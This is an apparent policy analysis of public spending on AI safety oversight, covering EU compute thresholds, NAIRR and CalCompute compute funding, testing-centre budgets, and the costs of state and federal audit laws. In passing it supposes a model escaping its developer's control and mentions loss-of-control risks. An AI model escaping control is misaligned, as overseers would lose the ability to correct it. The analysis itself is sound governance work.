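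Training computation is a weaker guide to capability than it was when the EU chose the threshold, because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that the computation needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14. If that continued after the EU adopted the Act in June 2024, a developer in December 2026 could match a June 2024 model trained with 10^25 FLOP using only about 7 × 10^23. Even at the slowest rate in the range, the developer would need about 2.3 × 10^24, well below the threshold.

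More recent work suggests that this may exaggerate the problem for small models. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested many of the improvements separately and found that much of the gain appears only at large scale. If they are right, efficiency has helped the biggest developers far more than small ones. Computation would then remain a better guide to who has the most capable models, though still a poor guide to whether a particular model is dangerous.

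Distillation also weakens the link between training compute and capability. A developer trains a small model on the answers of a more capable one, which gives it some of the larger model's abilities with little computation. DeepSeek did this in 2025 with its reasoning model R1. One of the resulting models, with 32 billion parameters, beat OpenAI's o1-mini on a well-known mathematics competition, although its training had used only about a third of the EU threshold by the usual formula. The Act counts the computation a developer uses to generate training data, but producing the answers generally takes far less computation than training the model that produces them.

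A developer can also improve a model's results after training by letting it compute for longer on each question, and this computation doesn't count towards the threshold. Toby Ord argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that a rapid shift to this kind of computation could derail regulation based on training thresholds. Two users could get very different abilities from the same model, depending on how much each spent.

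Even among the largest models, more computation does not always mean more ability. Epoch AI argued in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) that OpenAI had probably trained GPT-5, the newer and better model, with less computation because it had found more effective ways to use it. Epoch expected this to be a temporary exception. Both models were probably above 10^25 FLOP, so the EU rule would have applied to both, but a regulator who assigned staff in proportion to computation would have given more attention to GPT-4.5, the weaker model.

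*On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Sara Hooker, 2024) concluded from problems like these that the thresholds were shortsighted and likely to fail at reducing risk. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposed basing the strictest rules on characteristics of the company, such as how much it spends on AI research. This would cover a dangerous small model from a large developer but miss a dangerous model from a small company, and companies might argue about what counts as AI research.

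Defenders of the threshold accept most of these criticisms but think they target the wrong use of it. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) described compute as an imperfect measure of risk that works well as a first filter. The threshold should pick out the models that deserve a closer look, and tests and risk assessments should then determine which safeguards a model needs. Pistillo and colleagues (2025) also supported using compute thresholds as an initial filter in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*.

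This is a good defence of the Act's threshold, because the Act allows exceptions in both directions. A provider whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model does not pose systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if it is as capable as those above, either on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. The criteria include the model's performance on tests and its number of users.

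It is a weaker defence of using the threshold to plan a budget. Arguing over exceptions and looking for dangerous models below the threshold both take staff time, but the calculation above includes neither because it counts only models above the threshold. If distillation and better algorithms produce more capable small models, the office may need more people even if that count stays the same.

The Commission can change the threshold without a new law by adopting a delegated act, which Parliament or the Council can block within three months, or six if they extend the deadline, but cannot amend. The Act requires the Commission to do this when necessary to keep up with technological changes such as better algorithms and more efficient hardware. Greater efficiency could justify lowering the threshold to cover small models that have become dangerous, or raising it so the office doesn't spend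 time on models that have become ordinary.

Industry wants a higher threshold. The technology lobby group CCIA, whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, complained in November 2025 that the omnibus had missed a chance to raise the "outdated compute threshold", according to Euronews (2025). Some US state laws already use 10^26 FLOP. If the Commission did the same, it could assign some of the staff this freed to monitor models between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP and designate any that turned out to be dangerous.

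## Requests for publicly funded computing capacity

Neither NIST's request for CAISI nor the European Commission's estimate for the AI Office has a separate line for computing power. Governments usually request computing power as part of much bigger programmes that also serve universities and small companies. The largest US plan of this kind, the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), was priced at $2.6 billion over six years.

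Computing capacity is harder to justify than staff. An agency can hire ten people, see how they do and hire more the next year, but it has to pay for most of a supercomputer before anyone uses it. The machine loses value quickly because newer chips do the same work for less. Safety researchers also usually share the machine with other scientists, so a committee has to decide how much of the price to count as safety spending.

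### Buying, renting and borrowing

The NAIRR Task Force's *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023) allows up to 20 per cent of a machine's purchase price each year for support staff, maintenance and power. At that rate, a $90 million machine would need about $110 million more over a six-year life, for a total of roughly $33 million a year including the purchase. If the agency had to replace it after three years, the total would rise to about $48 million a year.

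| Option | What the agency pays for | Usual budget line | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying | The machine, then staff, power and repairs | Capital, then operating money | The machine may be out of date before the agency can replace it |
| Renting | The hours it uses | Operating money every year | A gap in funding can stop the tests |
| Donated access | Little beyond its own staff time | None | The developer can limit or withdraw the access |

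Renting computers suits a testing centre whose work comes in bursts, such as in the weeks before a company releases a model. A purchased machine that sits idle half the time costs twice as much per useful hour as one in constant use. Buying makes more sense for steady work, or for classified tests that an agency can't run on an ordinary commercial cloud.

With donated access, a developer lets the testers use a model on the company's machines for free. This saves public money, but the budget doesn't show the committee how much the centre relies on the companies it tests. It also works badly for the Chinese models that NIST wants CAISI to analyse, because the testers would send questions about weapons to a Chinese company's servers. If the developer has published the model, CAISI can run it on American machines, but then it has to buy or rent them.

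### NAIRR: a $2.6 billion plan and $30 million a year

In 2020, Congress ordered a study of a National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR). The Task Force proposed a shared pool of computing power, data and software for American researchers, students and small companies. Its four goals were to "spur innovation", increase the diversity of talent, improve capacity and "advance trustworthy AI". The Task Force mentioned AI safety among several research areas that might benefit, along with auditing and reducing bias, but its budget tables reserve no money for safety.

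To estimate the cost, the Task Force started with what one federal agency had spent on advanced computing from 2016 to 2021. It adjusted this figure because researchers had wanted more computing time than the agency's machines could supply. By this estimate, the agency would have needed just over $1 billion for about 19,000 users, or $53 million per thousand users.

The Task Force then allowed for rapid growth in AI research and added data, software and training, which raised the cost of resources to $2.25 billion, but it did not show how much each of these added. At $53 million per thousand users, that sum would pay for computing for about 42,000 people. Another $370 million would go to an organisation to run NAIRR and $30 million to outside evaluators.

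This method measures how much computing researchers would use if somebody else paid for it. A committee can check the number of users and the price of machines, but not what the research would achieve. The average is about $53,000 per person over six years, but use varies widely. The Task Force cited an estimate of $1.6 million for training a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, which was small even then. A few safety researchers who wanted to train their own models could use up the shares of hundreds of other people.

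Under the plan for evaluating NAIRR, outside evaluators would compare its results with what would probably have happened without it. They would look first at outputs, then at outcomes in years four to six, and then at wider effects in years seven to nine. By then the first machines would be at or near the end of their six-year lives, and Congress would already have paid for several rounds of new ones, at $750 million every two years.

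Congress has funded a much smaller version. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for much of the country's academic research, launched a NAIRR pilot in 2024. For 2026, the House committee proposed $25 million for it and the Senate committee proposed $30 million, according to the Council of Graduate Schools' *House Appropriations CJS FY 2026 Bill Summary* (2025) and *Senate Appropriations CJS FY 2026 Bill Summary* (2025). The final bill included $30 million, as MacKenzie reports in *Minibus Boosts Funding for Key Tech Agencies, Programs* for the advocacy group ARI.

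That is about 7 per cent of the $440 million a year in the Task Force's plan. If all of it went to computing at the Task Force's average rate, it would serve about 3,400 users. Even if safety researchers got a tenth of the money, they would share only $3 million. ARI's president, Brad Carson, welcomed the bill as a sign that both parties were "prioritizing American leadership on AI".

The CREATE AI Act would make NAIRR permanent. It aims to "expand access to computing power and datasets for AI research", according to the summary that accompanies the House Science Committee's *H.R. 2385, CREATE AI Act* (2026). The bill spent more than a year in committee before members approved it by 29 votes to 0 on 25 June 2026, according to LegiScan's *CREATE AI Act of 2025* (2025). They approved the $20 million a year for CAISI the same day. Senators from both parties had reintroduced their own version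 in April (ASME's *Senate Reintroduces Bipartisan CREATE AI Act to Codify National AI Research Resource*).

According to PolicyRisk, the House bill as introduced would let federal agencies contribute funds or equipment to NAIRR and let companies donate cash, services or property. Congress would fund a basic amount of free computing for users, who would pay the cost of anything beyond it. These sources would make NAIRR less dependent on a single appropriation. But well-funded users could buy more computing time, and a safety researcher without a large grant might be limited to the free allowance.

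In 2026 NSF found another way to limit its own costs when it announced a $100 million programme for up to ten regional computing hubs. States, universities, companies and charities would pool their resources to provide the machines, while NSF would pay for coordination, staff development and training. The programme's stated aim is scientific discovery, and the partners who supply the machines will presumably have a say in who uses them.

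### CalCompute: a price for the study, none for the machine

California's proposed public computing cluster, CalCompute, first appeared in SB 1047, an AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. An early version of the bill gave the cluster a "primary focus" on research into the safe and secure deployment of large AI models and on "fostering equitable innovation". The bill appropriated no money for the cluster.

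CalCompute returned in SB 53, which became law in 2025. Its aim is now AI that is "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable" (CounselStack). The law requires a group of 14 academics, union representatives, technology experts and others to design the cluster so that it supports research that benefits the public and widens access to computing. A legislative analysis from September 2025 still described the purpose as "AI research and safety testing" (California Legislature), but the law reserves no computing time for safety tests.

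The only firm cost figure legislators had was $2.5 million for the group's work and its report. That figure appears in the fiscal analysis in the Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53* (2025) and is based on an estimate from the state's Government Operations Agency, which could not provide a breakdown. The committee's staff described the cost of operating the cluster as "unknown but potentially significant" and did not estimate the cost of building it. The largest single award in the NAIRR plan was $200 million, 80 times the estimated cost of California's study.

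Paying for a study before deciding on a machine is reasonable. But the law also requires CalCompute to include a "fully owned and hosted cloud platform", which seems to rule out relying entirely on rented machines. The group's report, due by 1 January 2027, must include an analysis of the cost of building and maintaining the cluster. If renting is cheaper, the legislature may have to change the law to allow it.

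It is unclear whether California has funded even the study. The CalCompute section takes effect only once the legislature appropriates money for it. CalCompute does not appear in the lists in the Legislative Analyst's Office's *General Fund Discretionary Spending in the 2026‑27 Spending Plan* (2026), which include items as small as $200,000, well below the study's estimated cost. It was also not on the agenda when a Senate budget subcommittee considered technology spending in April. The only SB 53 item there was one technology post and $360,000 for consultants to carry out other parts of the law (Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review's *Subcommittee No. 4 Agenda* (2026)).

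Yet StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources to help communities keep pace* reported on 1 December 2026 that a CalCompute consortium was preparing an assessment of the state's computing resources and workforce needs. The money for this work could have come from another part of the budget or from outside the state government. One group has sought donations on the crowdfunding site Manifund to fund research for the report, partly to build "momentum" for the legislature to pay for the cluster (*CalCompute framework report research funding*).

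### The UK cancels and revives its investment

The UK's AI Research Resource is a group of publicly funded AI supercomputers, chiefly Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge. In November 2023 the Conservative government raised its investment in the resource from £100 million to £300 million and promised the new AI Safety Institute priority access. Priority access is not a fixed share of computing capacity, so it does not show how much of the £300 million was for safety.

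In August 2024, a month after taking office, the Labour government shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects, made up of £500 million for the AI Research Resource and £800 million for a separate supercomputer in Edinburgh. Ministers said that their predecessors had announced the projects without setting aside the money. The promises therefore resembled American authorisations, which approve funding without providing it.

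The government soon changed course. In January 2025 it promised to expand the AI Research Resource twentyfold by 2030, and in June it revived the Edinburgh supercomputer with up to £750 million. Ministers justified both mainly by citing scientific and economic benefits. Changes in risk can hardly explain the decisions, because the AI systems that AISI tests had not become safer in August 2024 or more dangerous the following January.

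A smaller programme shows how a government can avoid buying machines that it can't afford to run. Four new university computing centres will share £76 million for equipment and five years of expert support, according to Innovate UK's *New national computing resources to open doors for researchers*. The programme's stated aims are to "drive economic growth and keep the UK at the cutting edge of science". AISI would have little use for two of the four centres, because they will use general-purpose processors, which are poorly suited to running large AI models.

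### Counting only what safety adds to the cost

When safety researchers share a machine with other scientists, a committee could easily count too much or too little of the cost as safety spending. Suppose a government would buy a $200 million supercomputer for climate and medical research anyway, and adding 10 per cent more capacity for AI safety work would cost another $20 million. The safety benefits need to justify only the extra $20 million. If climate and medical research justified only $150 million of the original price, the safety benefits would have to justify the remaining $50 million as well as the $20 million.

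Extra public computing capacity helps safety research only if safety researchers get to use it. Reserving a share for them would guarantee this, and the operators could lend unused time to others. Without a reserved share, the operators could at least report each year how many computing hours went to safety projects. Someone would have to define a safety project, though, and applicants would have a reason to use the label if it helped them get computing time.

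Public compute can also speed up development of the technology that worries safety researchers. According to the House summary, the CREATE AI Act would help more researchers "develop and test advanced AI systems". A university team might use its time on NAIRR to find dangerous flaws or to make models more capable, and some projects would do both. The number of users, one of the Task Force's suggested measures, would not distinguish between these uses.

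### Sizing the compute for a testing centre

A testing centre can estimate its own needs more directly:

annual compute cost = models tested × runs per model × cost per run

A run is one attempt by a model at one task. A centre might test 40 models a year on 500 tasks, using four different set-ups of tools and instructions and making ten attempts at each task per set-up because results vary. It would need 20,000 runs per model, or 800,000 a year. Forty models a year would be a heavy workload by current standards, since CAISI had completed little more than 40 assessments in total by May 2026.

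The cost per run depends mainly on how many tokens the model reads and writes. At an assumed price of $5 per million tokens, a question that takes 10,000 tokens costs five cents. A short agent task, such as trying to break into a practice network, might take a million tokens and cost $5. A long one might take ten million and cost $50. The base case below assumes that 80 per cent of runs are questions, 15 per cent are short agent tasks and 5 per cent are long ones. These prices and workloads are illustrative, and a centre would replace them with figures from its own bills.

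| Assumptions | Annual compute cost |
|---|---|
| Base case | $2.6 million |
| Eight models a year instead of 40 | $0.5 million |
| Long tasks make up 20 per cent of runs, with fewer questions | $8.6 million |
| Long tasks take 100 million tokens each | $20.6 million |

In the base case, long tasks make up one run in twenty but account for about three-quarters of the cost. A committee should therefore ask how many long tasks the centre plans to run and how long each will take. The number of models matters less than it seems, because testing one model thoroughly can cost more than asking a hundred models simple questions.

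IFP sets compute at 8 per cent of staff costs, which gives $5.7 million for its full-sized CAISI. This is about twice the base case but just over a quarter of the highest figure in the table. For the same number of staff, the four estimates range from less than 1 per cent to about 29 per cent of staff costs.

The sizing formula leaves out some large costs. Staff have to try out new tests many times before using them, and may need to retrain a model to see whether someone could remove its safeguards. Donated access would lower the bill, perhaps to almost nothing for some models. A centre that relies on it could still estimate the market price, so that the committee would know what the tests would cost if a developer withdrew its help.

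### Taking compute from the companies

A government could also require AI companies to devote some of their own computing power to safety research, which would cost the public budget much less. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models how a regulator might do this. In the model, a company starts by giving 45 per cent of its compute to customers, 5 per cent to safety research and 50 per cent to research that makes its models more capable. The regulator wants to reduce the chance of a catastrophe without cutting service to customers too much or delaying progress by more than a year.

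The extra safety compute can come from customers or from capability research. Taking it from capability research slows progress, which gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability. But it also lengthens the period society spends at each dangerous level. Customers wait longer for better models and for the computing power that capability research would free once finished.

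Whether extra safety compute should come from customers or capability research depends partly on the share of all compute that customers would have after capability research ended. In Gan's baseline, it should come from customers if that share would exceed 63.5 per cent. Below that, capability research should contribute too. The answer also depends on how much research a company does now. Gan cites one leading company's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73 per cent of compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. At that level, capability research would be the better source regardless of what happened after that research ended.

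When the extra compute comes from customers and is concentrated early on, the chance of a catastrophe in the baseline falls from 75 to 51 per cent. From a starting chance of 25 per cent, it falls to 14. Few budget documents give a committee anything this close to an estimate of risk reduction. But the starting probabilities and the rate at which safety research reduces danger are assumptions, and Gan calls the results "a conditional scenario built from risk judgments". The results apply to a single company's research and do not show what an extra dollar for CAISI or NAIRR would achieve.

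Gan argues that safety knowledge can protect people for longer if researchers gain it early, so the same compute is worth more at the start. If that also holds for public testing, a continuing resolution that delays a centre's compute money by six months does more harm than is visible in the budget figures, even if Congress later provides the full amount.

In Gan's scenario, the company's total compute doubles every six months, so the compute set aside for safety, at a constant 5 per cent of the total, grows sixteenfold in two years. Under IFP's formula, a public centre's compute budget would grow only as fast as its pay bill.

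## Testing and audit mandates: what fiscal committees count and who pays

A law that makes AI companies test their models, or hire someone to audit them, puts most of the cost on the companies. The government still has to pay analysts to read the reports and lawyers to enforce the law. State fiscal committees look mainly at these public costs, which may be only a small part of the total.

California has tried this twice. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 and signed SB 53 in 2025. Over that time, the plan went from a new regulator with its own fees to a few posts in existing departments.

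### From a new regulator to a reporting duty

As of June 2024, SB 1047 would have required developers to get a third-party audit of the largest AI models before using or releasing them. A new Division of Frontier Models would have overseen the process and the Attorney General would have enforced the rules, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047*.

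The July version, as recorded in LegiScan's *Bill Text*, also created a Board of Frontier Models and let the division charge fees and keep them in a dedicated fund, so the companies would have paid for at least part of their own supervision. The bill as first introduced, California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act*, let the division spend the fees only after the legislature appropriated them.

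The Assembly Appropriations Committee removed the division in August, when it passed the bill with what Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) describes as significant amendments. Supporters said that the change streamlined the bill and that the Attorney General had always been the enforcer. The board remained in the final text, California Legislature's *SB 1047*, under which the Government Operations Agency would have updated the definition of a covered model every year with the board's approval.

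In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models without considering how people used them. He did not raise the cost to the state. He also wrote that California could not "wait for a major catastrophe to occur", a line the Assembly's privacy committee later quoted.

SB 53 did not create a new board. The July 2025 version of the bill would have required large developers to publish safety protocols, report serious incidents to the Attorney General and, from 2030, hire an independent auditor every year. By September the legislature had dropped the audits and the Attorney General's power to update the definition of a large developer, according to the privacy committee. It had also raised the revenue threshold to $500 million, so the main duties would apply to fewer companies.

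These changes made the law cheaper to run, but they also reduced what the state could find out. The 2024 bill would have had an outsider check a company's work, whereas under SB 53 officials mostly read what the company sends them. Under its method, the fiscal committee counts the saving from a change like this but not the lost information.

### Ninety-nine bills on one agenda

SB 1047 came before the Senate Appropriations Committee on 6 May 2024, along with 98 other measures. All but three were candidates for the suspense file, a list of costly bills that the committee decides on together. The chair, Anna Caballero, said at an August hearing that any bill costing the General Fund, the state's main account, more than "$100,000 or $150,000" goes on the file (CalMatters, *Senate Standing Committee on Appropriations*, 2024). Almost any bill that requires the state to hire another lawyer would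 probably meet that threshold.

The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, was sitting in for an absent committee member at the May hearing, according to CalMatters' transcript. The committee voted 7–0 to put SB 1047 on the file and, ten days later, 5–0 to release it with amendments. LegiScan's *Votes* (2024) shows that the full Senate then passed it 32–1.

Another AI bill, SB 970 by Angelique Ashby, the member Wiener had replaced on 6 May, did not get out of committee. The list of results from the California Senate Appropriations Committee (2024) records only that members held the bill, so a supporter who wanted to try again could not tell from it whether the problem was the cost, the policy or something else.

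CapRadio's *California's suspense file shapes legislative agenda for final weeks of session* (2024) calls the procedure "somewhat opaque". Caballero told the station that it was "an inexact process" and that her committee had been looking for less expensive bills and cost-cutting amendments because the state had a deficit.

This gives bill authors a strong reason to shift costs away from the state, even if the total goes up. A test that costs the state $1 million may endanger a bill. If the bill instead requires each developer to buy the same test privately for $2 million, the cost to the state falls to almost nothing.

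### What the committee counted in SB 53

The Assembly Committee on Appropriations considered SB 53 on 20 August 2025, while the bill still required audits. The table shows which costs the committee's staff estimated and adds two rows for items they left out.

| Who bears the cost or gains the benefit | What for | Staff estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Justice | Receiving incident reports, investigating, publishing, suing | $1.1 million in the first year, then $2 million a year |
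| Government Operations Agency | Planning the CalCompute public computing cluster | $2.5 million |
| University of California | Running the cluster | Unknown, potentially significant |
| Labor Commissioner | Enforcing whistleblower protections | Unknown, potentially significant |
| Courts | Hearing cases | About $1,000 per courtroom hour, number of cases unknown |
| Developers | Safety protocols, reports, audits | None |
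| The public | Fewer or less serious disasters | None |

The Justice Department's money would pay for outside consultants and eight staff. The staff would be attorneys, analysts, IT specialists and legal secretaries, and none of them would test models. The department said it could not take on the work without new funding.

The staff mentioned the case for acting before harm occurs, but referred members to the policy committees for a full discussion. Those committees had already approved the bill 12–0 and 10–0. Leaving the danger to the policy committees lets the fiscal committee consider the cost without repeating the whole debate, but no committee has the job of deciding whether the reduction in danger is worth the cost.

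Late amendments soon made the estimate out of date by sending the incident reports to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, whose costs the bill's fiscal analysis never covered. Six months later, the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026) listed the Governor's proposal to give that office two posts and $618,000 a year. The Justice Department still requested eight posts and $2.2 million for the first year, although the reports would now go to the other office. The committee's staff called the department's figure roughly consistent with the earlier estimate and did not comment on the change in its workload.

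The Governor requested 11 posts and at least $3.2 million for SB 53, including the technology post on another subcommittee's agenda. For comparison, the Office of Emergency Services has 1,914 posts and the Justice Department has 6,093. Both SB 53 items were on the list that the subcommittee planned to discuss only if members had questions.

On the same list, the Office of Emergency Services requested three posts and $668,000 to help cities and counties plan for pets during evacuations, compared with two posts for handling reports of critical AI incidents. The state was estimating workload, and hundreds of local governments have evacuation plans, while only a few companies develop frontier models. But workload is a poor guide to how much the state should spend, because one report about a model that has escaped its developer's control could matter more than all the other reports that year.

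### Costs outside the state's accounts

In their analysis of a bill, Appropriations Committee staff tell members whether the state must reimburse local governments for a new duty. For SB 53, they concluded that it did not have to. They do not treat companies the same way, and they did not estimate what an annual audit would cost a developer.

A bill's fiscal estimate can depend on whom it regulates. AB 1018, a bill to protect people from biased automated decisions, could cost state and local agencies millions of dollars, according to StateScoop (*California's high-risk-AI bill projected to costs agencies millions, according to report*). The State Water Resources Control Board alone expected to spend millions. A law that placed the same burden only on private companies would have a much smaller fiscal estimate.

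Opponents can fill the gap with their own numbers. Encina Advisors' *Economic Analysis* (2024), an industry-commissioned study of SB 1047, warned that AI companies might leave California and estimated the jobs and income tax at stake. It said that California had 32 of the 50 most promising private AI companies on a Forbes list, and that the California companies had received 91.1 per cent of the "global total" of AI funding. The funding figure comes from the same list, so it probably covers only those 50 companies, not the whole industry.

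A fiscal estimate can legitimately count the tax revenue a state would lose if companies left. But a disaster would also cost the state money in emergency response, medical care and lost taxes. An estimate that counts the revenue lost from departing companies but not the possible savings from preventing disasters will be biased against regulation.

A safety law's cost to companies is only what they spend beyond what they would have spent without it. New York's legislature found that the major developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily. A law that mostly requires what they already do will cost them little, but it will also make people only a little safer. The gain comes mainly from companies that would otherwise have done less, or would have stopped when competition increased. Opponents who count a company's whole safety budget as a cost of the law make the same mistake as supporters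 who credit the law with everything that budget achieves.

### New York bills the developers

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act keeps the cost off the general budget in a different way. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act creates an office inside the Department of Financial Services, which regulates the state's banks and insurers.

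The act, as written in New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, gives the office substantial work. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours. Large developers must also send a summary every three months, or on another agreed schedule, of any assessment of catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The office must review the incident reports and, from 2028, publish an annual report. It can also write regulations.

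The department will charge large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, "pro rata shares" of all the direct and indirect costs of administering the act. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but they do not have to pay a share.

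The act specifies the office's task and the official it reports to, but not the number of posts. The department therefore decides how big the office should be, and the companies pay for it. The clause on shares does not explain how the department should divide the cost.

Suppose the office had 20 staff at $300,000 each, close to the average for California's two emergency-office posts. Staffing would cost $6 million a year, so six developers paying equal shares would each owe $1 million. That is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million, but 0.002 per cent for one that takes in $50 billion. If the department instead divided the cost in proportion to revenue, and the six companies together took in $200 billion, the company with $500 million would owe about $15,000.

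The charge may not cover enforcement in court. The Attorney General brings those cases, and that office is separate from the department that collects the charge, so New York taxpayers may have to pay for the lawyers. The Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

### Illinois requires an outside audit

Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to have an independent audit by a private auditor every year from 2028. If a developer hires its own auditor, as an earlier version of SB 53 would have required, the money never passes through the state budget, so a fiscal committee will see almost no cost, even though the audits could cost more than New York's whole office.

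An audit can go deeper than a company's own report because the auditor can compare what the company promised with what its staff did, and can look at records that no official would see. But someone in government still has to read the results and act on them. The August 2025 version of California's bill would have sent the Attorney General only a high-level summary of each audit, within 30 days of the audit's completion. That would have kept the state's cost of reviewing audits low, but the summary might have left out important details.

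An auditor may go easy on a client it wants to keep. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo and colleagues, supports this concern with evidence from another field, an experiment with pollution audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the usual system, factories chose and paid their auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the real figures were higher. The researchers assigned some auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked part of their work. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

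A state could copy most of this without using general tax money. It could charge developers for the audits, as New York charges them for its office, and then assign and pay the auditors itself. But few organisations can audit a frontier developer, so random assignment might mean choosing between two or three firms, some of which already work for it.

Penalties can help only if they are large enough. The August version of SB 53 set fines of up to $10 million for a developer but only $10,000 per violation for an auditor. A fine that small would have done little to deter an auditor with a contract worth millions, though the risk to its reputation might have deterred it more.

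California legislators have also considered who should be allowed to audit AI. AB 1405 would have AI auditors enrol through the Government Operations Agency and meet minimum standards (California Senate Judiciary Committee, *AB 1405*, 2025). A public register makes it easier to find auditors and exclude bad ones. But running the register and handling complaints brings back a little of the public cost that private audits were supposed to avoid.

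### The federal testing bills

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would set up an evaluation programme in the Department of Energy. Developers would have to take part before releasing the most advanced AI systems, and a company that broke this rule would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The programme would also collect data on the likelihood of events such as a loss of control over an AI system.

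Testing models itself is likely to cost the government far more than reading company reports, because its staff would need computing power, secure facilities and knowledge of each model. It could also cost companies more than an audit if the tests delayed a release.

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), by Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, relies more on companies' own disclosures. According to a Politico report cited by Lau and colleagues, Trahan was rewriting the bill in November 2026 and might go ahead without Obernolte. The new version would expand incident reporting, override only state laws that are less strict, and add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement.

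The June draft sponsored by Obernolte and Trahan shows how much such an audit might involve. Under its definitions, licensed private auditors would judge whether a developer's safeguards were good enough for the benefits of its model to outweigh the catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Legislators don't usually get such an explicit comparison from their own staff.

The result would depend almost entirely on the probability. Suppose a model had a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing $10 billion in damage. The expected loss would be $1 million a year, less than the benefits of almost any successful commercial model. If the chance were 1 in 10, the expected loss would be $1 billion a year. Two honest auditors could reach opposite conclusions because they disagreed about a probability that neither could measure well.

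Any Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimate for an earlier version of the FRONTIER Act would need revising after Trahan's changes. The largest federal cost of the Hawley and Blumenthal bill would probably be the Energy Department's testing programme. CBO would account for the FRONTIER Act's audit requirements mainly in its separate review of costs to companies.

### When Congress counts private costs

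At least on paper, Congress accounts for private costs better than California's fiscal committees do. Under the Unfunded Mandates Reform Act of 1995, CBO must state whether a bill's direct cost to companies would exceed $100 million in 1996 dollars, now a little over $200 million, in any of the first five years. The threshold for costs to state and local governments is half that.

An audit duty could easily stay below the private-sector threshold. If ten developers each spent $10 million a year on audits, the total would be $100 million, about half the threshold. Each would have to spend more than $20 million to exceed it. A ban on releasing untested models could cost much more, because CBO may count the income a company loses as well as the money it spends. If CBO cannot make a reasonable estimate, it can say so.

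A bill can proceed even if its estimated cost to companies exceeds the private-sector threshold. Members can raise a procedural objection to large unfunded costs on state and local governments, but not to costs on companies, whatever their size. Opponents can quote the cost estimate, but supporters get no comparable estimate of the harm the bill would prevent.

The act also exempts provisions that are necessary for national security. Supporters of AI testing often present it as a national security measure, so a bill about weapons and foreign threats might get less scrutiny of its private costs than a public safety bill that required the same tests. CBO would have to decide which provisions qualified.

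Benefits are assessed later, after Congress has voted. If a law tells an agency to write detailed testing rules, another part of the act generally requires the agency to assess the costs and benefits of any rule above a similar threshold, though independent regulatory commissions are exempt. At that stage the agency can adjust how companies test, but it can't decide whether the law should exist.

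### Should developers pay for their own regulator?

California would pay for its SB 53 posts from the General Fund, so they would compete with schools and prisons for money every year. A fee on developers avoids much of that competition. It also puts the cost on the companies whose products create the risk, and they can pass it on to their customers. The regulator's income can grow with the number of developers, without a new argument in the legislature.

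A proposed California ballot initiative would have created a seven-member AI Safety Commission that could delay some increases in a model's capabilities. The Legislative Analyst's Office, the state's nonpartisan fiscal adviser, estimated in *A.G. File No. 2025-034* (2026) that running the commission would cost tens of millions of dollars a year. Companies would have paid registration fees and an annual charge of up to 0.5 per cent of their California revenue. At the maximum rate, the annual charge would raise $30 million from $6 billion of revenue.

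A regulator funded by fees still needs startup money, because it has to hire people before it can send out bills. The initiative would let the state lend the commission up to $10 million, which the commission would repay with interest within three years of the first annual charges. The Legislative Analyst's Office also warned that companies might change their research or investment in California, with an uncertain effect on tax revenue. It did not mention any public money the commission might save by preventing a disaster.

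Critics fear that a regulator will become dependent on the companies that fund it. The usual reply is that a company cannot withhold a compulsory charge as it could a donation or a contract payment. That is mostly right, but a company can still stop paying by leaving, which matters more in an industry with six companies than in one with hundreds. If one of six large AI developers left New York, the department would have to cut its office or charge each of the other five 20 per cent more, assuming they all paid equal shares.

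The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American nuclear reactors, has faced this problem for decades. Since 1990 Congress has required it to recover most of its budget from the companies it regulates. Companies pay about $5 million a year for each operating reactor and more than $300 for each hour that NRC staff spend on their applications. About a dozen reactors closed between 2013 and 2022, which left fewer owners to share the fixed costs. In 2019 Congress capped the annual fee for each reactor.

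The NRC has sometimes been too lenient with a plant owner. In late 2001 it let the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio run several weeks past the date by which NRC staff had wanted it inspected for cracks. After the shutdown, workers found that acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin lining to hold back the pressure. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the wish to save the owner money had strongly influenced the delay.

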